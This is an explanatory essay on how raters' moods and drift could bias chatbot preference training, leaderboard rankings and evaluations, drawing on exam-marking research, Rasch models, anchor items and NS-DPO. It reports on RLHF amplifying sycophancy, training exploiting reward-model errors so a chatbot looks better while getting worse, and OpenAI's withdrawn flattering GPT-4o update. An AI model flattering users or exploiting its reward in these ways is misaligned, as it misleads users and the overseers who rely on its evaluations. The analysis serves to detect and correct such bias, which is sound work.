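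Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call the style that strained raters would favour "survival level emotional authenticity". It includes validating the user immediately and unconditionally, mirroring their emotion, and taking time before suggesting a next step. They make five predictions about this style.

| Prediction | What a test would need |
|---|---|
| Raters prefer unconditional validation more as they see more distressing content | Each rater's choices and exposure over time, which companies do not publish |
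| Chatbots show the style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral questions | Answers from publicly available models |
| Chatbots trained by different groups of raters under different conditions differ most on prompts about trauma | Models with documented differences in their raters or working conditions |
| On distressing prompts, affected chatbots validate more, relative to how often they steer the user towards help | The same, including a model trained under standard conditions |
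| On borderline prompts, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, affected chatbots offer support rather than a formulaic refusal | The same |

Only the first prediction concerns the raters directly, and a correlation would not be enough to confirm it, because a rater's tasks may change as their exposure grows. Strain could affect preference labels if workers carry it over from jobs such as labelling violent content, or if they encounter disturbing conversations in the preference work itself. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and it doesn't show how often moderators also label preferences.

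The other four predictions concern chatbots' answers, which have many possible causes. A company may have wanted its chatbot to be more emotional, or written a system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation) that makes it so. The second prediction is the easiest to test but the least informative. It compares the hypothesis with an alternative in which ordinary training makes a chatbot warmer by the same amount on every topic. Few developers would want that, since a grieving user needs more sympathy than someone asking about tax rates, so good training could also produce a chatbot that is warmest on distressing topics.

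The proposed pilot study would compare three successive training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available model. It would collect five answers to each of 200 prompts at every stage, for 3,000 answers in total. This could show whether the measurements detect differences in emotional style, but not whether raters' feelings caused them. GPT-4o, rather than human raters, judged the newly generated comparisons used in one of the stages, so a change at that stage could show style passing from one model to another, but not where the style first came from. The paper includes no results from the pilot and no data on individual raters.

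### How training amplifies a preference

The later steps have better evidence. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how training strengthens sycophancy, which it defines as agreement with a user's false belief. The same mathematics applies to any trait that a reward model favours, including warmth.

Training reweights the starting model's own answers, giving an answer with reward r a weight of exp(r/λ). Sycophancy becomes more common if the sycophantic answers get more weight on average than the others. When training is gentle (a large λ), comparing the average rewards of the two groups is enough to predict the direction of the change. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes nothing, so even if a uniform shift in ratings entered the reward model, it would cancel out here.

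When a weaker penalty lets training change the model more, a few very high rewards can matter more than the average. Suppose every answer that corrects the user earns a reward of 1, while 90% of the answers that agree earn 0 and 10% earn 3. Correction has the higher average, 1 against 0.3. With a penalty of 10, training lowers the odds of agreement by about 6%. With a penalty of 0.5, it makes them 5.6 times higher, because training now strongly favors the rare answers that earn 3. A developer could therefore confirm that warm answers don't have a higher average reward and still end up with a chatbot that is too warm.

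The reward gap comes from what Shapira and colleagues call mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Counting wins in these pairs can mislead. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, that answer wins 54% of the time overall. But the reward model uses log-odds, which average −0.09 across the ten pairs and so favour correction. A company looking for an effect of mood on warmth should compare log-odds as well as the share of wins.

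The researchers measured how common such gaps are by adding a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The corrections scored higher on the rest, so the reward models did not generally score flattery above correction.

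They then tested whether the gap predicts how optimisation changes sycophancy. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and fell on the others. A version of the model that had gone through full reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its predecessor.

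The experiment supports the link from reward to behaviour, but doesn't show why raters prefer agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may find agreement more supportive, or may share the user's mistake. If they share it, the researchers conjecture, sycophancy should be worse when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. Mood could have a similar effect, because a user's mood may shape both the prompt and the rating, whereas a paid rater's mood has no such connection to the prompt. A miserable user may write a miserable prompt and then prefer the warm reply, so the reward model could learn to score warm replies to sad prompts more highly.

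The paper also derives the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing sycophancy. It amounts to a penalty on agreement. If warm answers received 0.12 more reward than accurate ones, subtracting 0.12 from warm answers would remove the advantage. But this requires a reliable way to detect the unwanted trait, and warmth is harder to treat as a defect than agreement with a falsehood. The same correction would prevent the chatbot from becoming warmer than its starting model, even if people wanted it to.

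All of this assumes that the reward model fits its data perfectly, but reward models make other errors, and training can exploit them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which a larger reward model stood in for true human judgement. The chatbot's score on the reward model used to train it kept rising after its score on the larger one had begun to fall. They also cite work by Rafailov and colleagues that found related problems in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Neither study involved mood, but they show that a chatbot can appear to improve while it gets worse. A shift in the labels would be one more error for training to exploit.

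### Why the usual test can miss it

Developers often test a reward model on labels held out from training. If those labels come from the same raters in the same month as the training labels, they contain the same shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call this a blind spot, and the tied job-application replies show how the test could even favour the worse reward model.

Suppose a company has many pairs of replies, one warm and one accurate, that people ordinarily consider equally good. During one month, raters choose the warm reply 53% of the time. A reward model that always favours warmth will match 53% of that month's held-out labels, while one that chooses at random will match 50%. With 10,000 labels, this difference would be far too large to be chance, and the company would keep the first model. On labels from an ordinary month, both would match 50%.

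Splitting the labels at random does not solve the problem, because both parts still come from the same month. The company could instead hold out a whole month, or all the labels from one contractor. If the reward model did much worse on the held-out labels, a likely cause would be something specific to the training period. That might be mood, but the prompts or the instructions could also have changed. Having different raters judge some of the same pairs later would remove the difference in prompts.

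Even that would miss a constant shift. If every contractor's raters are under strain all year, every month will look alike. The company would need to compare the ratings with those of people who work under different conditions, or with a standard that doesn't depend on preference. For example, it could plant mistakes in the job applications and count how many each reply mentioned.

### What 21 points means on a leaderboard

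Chatbot leaderboards usually use a scale borrowed from chess, called Elo. A Bradley–Terry gap of 1 equals 400/ln(10), or about 174 Elo points. The reward gap of 0.12 therefore becomes:

400 × log₁₀(0.53 / 0.47) = 21 points

A 21-point shift can be enough to change the order of a leaderboard. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which describes the software behind its leaderboard, includes a sample table of mid-2025 models in which fourth and tenth place were about 18 points apart. An extra 21 points would have lifted the tenth model to fourth.

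A shared mood shifts models' relative ratings only if it leads voters to favour some models' styles over others. If all the models are equally warm, their ratings don't change when voters care more about warmth. The effect also depends on when models are compared. For example, two equally good warm models might each normally tie with a plain one. If the first meets the plain model in weeks when voters want more warmth, it wins 53% of the votes and gains 21 points, while the second meets it in ordinary weeks, wins 50% and gains nothing. The leaderboard then shows the two warm models 21 points apart, even though they are equally good.

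If each warm model had collected half its votes in the unusual weeks, both would have gained about 10 points over the plain one and would still be tied with each other, as they should be. Their lead over the plain model would reflect voters' average taste over the whole period, so it would be smaller if the period included more ordinary weeks.

Arena, formerly LMArena, pools votes over time. According to its *FAQ*, its ratings are "shaped by all of our votes". Its *Leaderboard Changelog* lists many other changes of method between August 2025 and October 2026, but no scheme that gives older votes less weight. Pooling dilutes the effect of a passing mood on the score of a model that has been on the site for a year, but not on a new model's first score, which rests on votes from a short period.

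LMArena's policy of September 2025 may concentrate a new model's votes further. The site lists a public model once its score is stable, after at least 1,000 votes, and picks models for battles more often when their scores are uncertain. A score based on votes from before a model's public release counts only as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. The policy adjusts for some models appearing more often than others, but this would not correct for a change in the voters.

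Leaderboard operators sometimes deliberately use votes from different periods for different models. In July 2026, Arena updated the scores of one model, claude-fable-5, on four leaderboards to include only votes from July 1 onwards, so its scores came from a different period than most of its rivals' scores. This would matter only if voters' tastes had changed in a way that favoured or penalised the model's style.

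Ordinary margins of error don't account for mood-driven shifts in ratings. LMArena reports a confidence interval for each score and the range of ranks that the intervals allow. For a model with 1,000 votes against one equal opponent, the interval would be about 22 points either way, wide enough to hide a 21-point shift. With 20,000 votes it would narrow to about 5 points either way, and if all the votes came from the unusual weeks, the false lead would look well established.

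### Controlling for style and tone

Leaderboards can remove some of the advantage of a popular style. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the organisation where Chatbot Arena began, added answer length and the number of headings, bold phrases and list items as terms in its Bradley–Terry model. This estimates how much each feature helps an answer win and adjusts the AI models' scores accordingly. Arena reports that GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

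In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and to the emotional tone, or sentiment, of an answer. A Google model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 98 points, and positive answers did so 59% of the time. When the ranking also accounted for tone and emojis, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose.

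Those win rates do not isolate the effect of a cheerful tone, because better models may also be more cheerful. In the full analysis, tone mattered much less than length, with a coefficient of 0.029 for very positive answers against 0.238 for longer ones. Oddly, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. One of the post's examples of a very negative answer bluntly explains that nobody ever transported Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. Voters may have rewarded the correction despite the tone.

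It isn't clear whether the main rankings now adjust for tone. LMArena promised to add this adjustment to every category, but Arena's current description of its method mentions only style control, and Arena's *How It Works* lists the tone analysis among its research. Scale AI's rival leaderboard adjusts for length, formatting and loading time, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025). Loading time is relevant to mood because a slow reply might irritate a voter without being any worse.

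None of these controls would fully remove the effect of a temporary mood, because they estimate one average effect for the whole period. Suppose warmth adds an extra 0.12 in a quarter of the votes and nothing extra in the rest. A single term for warmth would subtract about 0.03 from every vote. Warm models would still be about 16 points too high on the votes from the unusual weeks and about 5 points too low on the others. Estimating the effect of warmth separately for each month would solve this. LMArena has not published its tone results by month, so they don't show whether voters' taste for cheerfulness changes.

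Arena's software can handle more terms of this kind. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from battles that interrupt an ordinary chat with one model. These voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias. Correcting for mood would be harder, because Arena has a record of which answer was on the left but not of how the voter felt.

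Errors in the votes can affect automatic evaluations as well as the leaderboard and any models trained on the votes. Arena has offered automatic evaluations since July 2026, and its *Product Changelog* describes them as ranking models with reward models based on millions of users' preferences. If a shift in the votes carried over into one of those reward models, it could affect the scores of chatbots that no voter saw during the unusual weeks.

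### A flattering update and a good mood

Feelings affected a real product in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, but they were probably integral feelings rather than moods. A user who likes flattery might give a flattering answer a thumbs-up whatever their mood. That preference is not drift, and collecting feedback from more users or over more months would not remove it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so the company already had plenty of potential raters.

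In that first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller account explains why its checks failed. Most of its standard evaluations looked good, and it had none that tracked sycophancy before a release. The company also ran A/B tests, in which a small group of users tries the new version while others keep the old one. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users' response was positive.

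The A/B tests had a problem similar to the one with held-out labels. They counted thumbs-up ratings, which were also part of the training reward. If users reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will do well on both the training reward and the tests. The tests could not expose the error because they relied on the same kind of judgement from the same people.

An A/B test gives some protection against mood. Both groups use ChatGPT during the same days, so good news or fine weather should make them about equally generous, and a shift common to both cancels when the company compares them. The new version's flattery is therefore a better explanation than a general good mood for why users preferred it.

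Mood could still have made the flattery more effective. If people who felt low were especially grateful for a chatbot that validated their doubts, the new version's advantage would have been larger among unhappy users than among cheerful ones. OpenAI did not report such a comparison. To make it, the company would have needed to ask users how they felt before they saw an answer, because a flattering answer can improve the reader's mood.

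## How examination boards measure and correct drifting markers

Examination boards have long checked whether essay markers change over time, because marking can take days or weeks and a candidate's result should not depend on when a marker reads the essay. Researchers describe each marker by their severity, the opposite of leniency. The studies below measured how much markers change, but they didn't track moods or other causes, so they can't show whether mood caused the changes.

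### How much markers change

Congdon and McQueen (2000) studied the marking of writing by 8,285 elementary-school pupils. Meadows and Billington's 2005 review of research on marking reports that 16 trained examiners worked over seven days, with two rating each piece. The first day's scripts were marked again at the end, so any difference had to come from the marking rather than the writing. Ten examiners were significantly more severe or more lenient on the last day than on the first. *Marker effects and examination reliability* (Baird, Hayes and colleagues, 2013) reports that nine raters became more severe and one more lenient, presumably the same ten.

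Drift causes errors when a board estimates each marker's severity once and adjusts all of that marker's marks by the same amount. Suppose a marker is 1 point too harsh on Monday and 3 points too harsh on Friday. Adding the average of 2 points to every mark leaves Monday's marks 1 point too high and Friday's 1 point too low.

*Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (Hoskens and Wilson, 2001) estimated the severity of essay raters in California over five successive periods. Both harsh and lenient raters drifted towards the mean. Some of this may be a statistical illusion, because raters who look extreme in the first period often do so partly through estimation error and will look more ordinary in the next. Supervisors also received feedback to pass on to raters during the marking, but the planned test of whether it helped was unsuccessful.

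Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, found no overall drift towards severity or leniency in England's national curriculum tests, but large changes within individual markers. An earlier report on the tests' English writing paper, *Changes in the severity of marking* (2009), found that on the shorter writing task, new markers began 0.9 of a mark below an expert panel's marks and experienced markers 0.4 below. By the fifth check, the new markers had become half a mark more lenient and the experienced ones a quarter of a mark. Both groups had moved closer to the panel's marks, so drift can make marking more accurate. However, these markers knew they could lose their jobs if they did poorly on the checks, and they may have been less careful with ordinary scripts.

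Other results are closer to what a passing mood would produce. Baird and colleagues describe Myford and Wolfe's study of 101 raters, in which unstable raters tended to be out of line on a single check rather than drift steadily. A bad mood or a single misread essay could cause that. Lunz and Stahl found unstable severity in two of three examinations, over marking periods of one to four days, and suggested fatigue and attitude as possible reasons.

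Drift can still have little effect on final results. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that several kinds of drift changed students' scores by less than one point in total, on tests with ranges of 432 to 582 points. The company sells scoring services, so it has an interest in that result. Baird and colleagues found no drift within a marking season in geography and psychology examinations in England. In psychology, however, a marker's severity in one year did not significantly predict their severity in another, so a board could not safely reuse an old estimate.

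### The many-facet Rasch model

Boards can correct for severity with the many-facet Rasch model, which Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used on the ratings of news summaries. For any two neighbouring scores, such as 3 and 4, it gives the natural logarithm of the odds of the higher one. A version that lets markers change over time is:

ln(P(4) / P(3)) = candidate's ability − task difficulty − marker's severity at that time − difficulty of the step from 3 to 4

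The last term is there because some steps on the mark scale are harder to reach than others. Markers may readily give a 4, for example, but almost never a 5.

Suppose a candidate has an ability of 1.5, the task has a difficulty of 0.3 and the step from a 3 to a 4 has a difficulty of 0.5. On Monday, the marker's severity is 0.2, so the log-odds are 0.5 and a mark that is either a 3 or a 4 will be a 4 about 62% of the time. By Friday, the marker's severity has risen to 0.7, so the log-odds are 0 and the chance of a 4 is 50%. A model that accounts for the change in severity can estimate the same ability from Friday's lower marks.

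The model can estimate the change only if the data overlap. If two markers score some of the same essays, the difference between their marks shows which of them is harsher. When severity can vary from day to day, the same person is in effect a different marker on Monday and on Friday, and only essays scored on both days connect the two. Without such essays, a drop in Friday's marks could mean that every marker became harsher or that Friday's candidates were weaker. Similarly, Baird and colleagues could not use the model to compare teams of markers, because each marker belonged to only one team.

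AI researchers have started to use the model too. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it separately to human and language-model ratings of summaries, with a term for each quality rated but none for time. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) applied it to nine language models rating hate speech and found that they differed from human raters in severity and in how much question order affected them.

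*CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-companionship chatbots, shows why judges' severity matters. It used three language models as judges and, to prevent favouritism, compared chatbots using only scores from judges made by other companies. Claude Opus 4.8 was the harshest judge, so the two judges left to score it gave scores that averaged 0.23 points above normal. The two judges left to score GPT-5.5 were close to normal. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first on a simple average, third after an adjustment for severity, and second in the benchmark's final ranking.

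The model can correct a level shift because it removes the same severity from every essay, but it may not correct a weight shift. For example, a marker might come to care more about spelling and less about argument, so that well-argued but misspelled essays lose half a point and weakly argued but tidy ones gain half a point. If the marker reads equal numbers of each, their average severity stays the same and the model corrects nothing. The shift may still be detectable, because some candidates' marks will no longer fit the model's predictions. Baird and colleagues found an unusually large number of such candidates and thought that interactions of this general kind were probably the reason.

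A better protection is to have markers score spelling and argument separately, then combine the scores using weights the board has fixed in advance. AI companies could do the same with warmth and accuracy. This works only if raters judge the two independently, and a rater charmed by a warm answer may also score it higher for accuracy.

### How many anchor items are enough

Boards get much of their overlapping data by hiding essays with known marks among the ordinary ones. In the examinations that Baird and colleagues studied, the chief examiner marked a set of answers in advance, and the system added them to each marker's work. Supervisors also re-marked ordinary answers, but they could see the first mark. Earlier research had found that seeing the first mark biases the second, so repeat ratings should be blind.

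To compare one year with another, boards can use trend scoring, in which current raters score responses from an earlier occasion, which serve as anchor items. The concern is that scoring may have become stricter or more lenient since then, as Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) describe in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*. An AI company could store a set of chatbot answers and have its raters score them again every month.

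The more anchors the company uses, the smaller the shift it can detect. Suppose raters use a 100-point scale, and the differences between first and second scores are independent, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of the average change is then 10 points divided by the square root of the number of anchors.

| Anchor items | Standard error | 95% margin of error | Chance of detecting a true 2-point shift |
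|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.8 points | ±3.6 points | 19% |
| 200 | 0.7 points | ±1.4 points | 81% |
| 400 | 0.5 points | ±1.0 points | 98% |

With 30 anchors, the company would miss a 2-point shift about four times out of five. Correcting for the estimated shift could also make the scores less accurate. If the raters had not changed, the estimate would typically be wrong by almost 2 points, and subtracting it would add that error to every new score. With 400 anchors, the correction would usually be within a point of the actual shift. In a job of 10,000 ratings, 400 anchors would add 4% to the work.

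The timing of the anchors also matters. Suppose the raters' shared mood moves all scores up or down by about 1 point from day to day. If the raters score all 400 anchors in one afternoon, the standard error for the month rises from 0.5 to 1.1 points, because the estimate includes that afternoon's mood. Spreading the anchors over ten days reduces the standard error to 0.6.

Anchors can also reveal a change in how much raters weight warmth against accuracy, if they include contrasting answers. A company could use 200 warm but inaccurate answers and 200 curt but accurate ones, and check whether the gap between the two groups' average scores has changed. The standard error of that change is 1 point, twice that of the overall shift.

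But raters may remember the anchors, or mark down an old chatbot answer because they have since seen better ones. The company can use the anchors to detect that the raters' standard has moved, but it still has to decide whether to return to the old one. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* similarly distinguishes adjusting for drift, which relates new scores to past ones, from using a statistical model of the raters to find the most accurate score for each response.

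### Designing a rating job

Preventing a shift from favouring one system is usually easier than estimating and removing it later. The table compares the main precautions an AI company could take.

| Precaution | What it does | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate competing systems in the same session | Cancels level shifts from the difference between systems | Weight shifts, and effort shifts that narrow the gap | New ratings of the old system for every comparison |
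| Put items in random order over hours and days | Gives each system a similar share of every kind of shift | A shift that lasts for the whole job | Slower results |
| Repeat stored items | Measures level shifts, and weight shifts if the items contrast; planted mistakes reveal effort shifts | The cause of the shift | About 4% more ratings in the example above |
| Spread the work over regions | Dilutes any shift that one region's raters share | Worldwide events | Recruitment, training and checks in more places |
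| Publish the time of each rating and an anonymous rater identifier | Lets outsiders look for all three kinds of shift | Corrects nothing by itself | Risk to raters' privacy |

The first precaution can double the cost of a test. A company that already has 1,000 ratings of its old chatbot must pay for another 1,000, collected alongside the ratings of the new one. It could save money by re-rating only 200 of the old answers as anchors, but its estimate of the gap between the two chatbots would be less precise.

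Random order keeps the comparison fair only if the system chooses when each item appears. If raters can pick from a list, they may leave long or difficult answers until late in the day, and tired raters will then score more of the answers from the chatbot that writes them. The system also needs to control which region rates each item. When one of ten equally large regions becomes 0.3 points harsher, the overall average falls by only 0.03, but the average for a chatbot whose answers all went to that region falls by 0.3.

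If a company published the time of each rating and an identifier for each rater, researchers could compare a rater's scores with that person's earlier ones. But a few months of exact times can reveal when someone sleeps, prays or looks after children, and a colleague might recognise the pattern. The company could instead publish only the local hour and the week, and give each rater a new identifier in every dataset. Outsiders could still study night work and changes from week to week, but not the effect of a football match on the following day's ratings.

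### Giving older preferences less weight

Another approach accepts that preferences change and trains the chatbot mainly on recent ones. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapted direct preference optimization, or DPO, a method that trains a chatbot on pairwise comparisons without a separate reward model. Their non-stationary version, NS-DPO, multiplies the contribution of each comparison by:

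weight = γ^(T − t − 1)

Here T is the current time step, t is the step at which the rater made the choice, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, the most recent choices have a weight of 1, those from 10 steps earlier 0.60, and those from 50 steps earlier 0.08. If γ were 1, the method would be ordinary DPO.

Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on artificial drift. In one experiment, they labelled the early part of a dataset with one reward model and the later part with another, then checked whether the chatbot had learned the later preferences. When most labels differed between the two reward models and the switch came late, NS-DPO predicted the new preferences up to 20% more accurately than the standard methods. In another experiment, opinions moved gradually from those of Americans to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO was right more than 60% of the time, compared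 with around 55% for the standard methods. It did about as well as DPO when preferences did not change.

In all of these tests, the new preferences were still correct at the end, but preferences shifted by a passing mood would not be. Suppose the data cover 100 steps with equal numbers of choices, and a shared mood in the last ten steps raises the preference for warm answers from 50% to 53%. Ordinary training gives those steps 10% of the weight, so the overall preference rises by 0.3 points. With γ at 0.95, the method gives them 40% of the weight, and the preference rises by 1.2 points. This quadruples the mood's effect on the chatbot, whose users may be back to their normal mood by the time it reaches them.

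It would reduce the effect of a mood that ended long ago but increase random error. With these settings, the 100 steps contain about as much information as 39 equally weighted ones. A company can't tell from choice dates alone whether a recent change will last. It could wait a few weeks and repeat some comparisons before giving the new preferences extra weight, though this would delay its response to a real change.

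### Asking raters how they feel

None of these methods shows whether mood caused a shift. To find out, a company would have to ask raters how they feel before each session and compare each person's choices in different moods. It should ask only a random half of the raters, since asking may itself change the ratings.

A large company would not need to ask raters about their mood for long. Detecting a 3-percentage-point difference in how often raters choose the warm answer would take about 4,400 choices in each mood if the choices were independent. At 50 choices a session, that is under 90 sessions per mood, but the real number would be higher because choices from the same session are likely to be alike.

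The privacy risk is considerable because a year of answers could suggest depression, a bereavement or trouble at home, even if a single answer reveals little. Raters also depend on the company for work, so they may not feel free to refuse even when the question is optional. A safer study would pay people the same whether or not they answered, have outside researchers keep the answers, and give the company only averages for large groups.

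The greatest danger is that a company would use the answers against the people who gave them. It might discard unhappy raters' labels or offer those raters fewer tasks. People who label violent or abusive material could then lose income because of distress the work caused. They would also learn to report that they felt fine, which would make the data useless for studying mood. The most helpful response needs only group averages. If a team's mood falls whenever it receives violent material, the company can shorten those shifts without knowing which raters felt worst.
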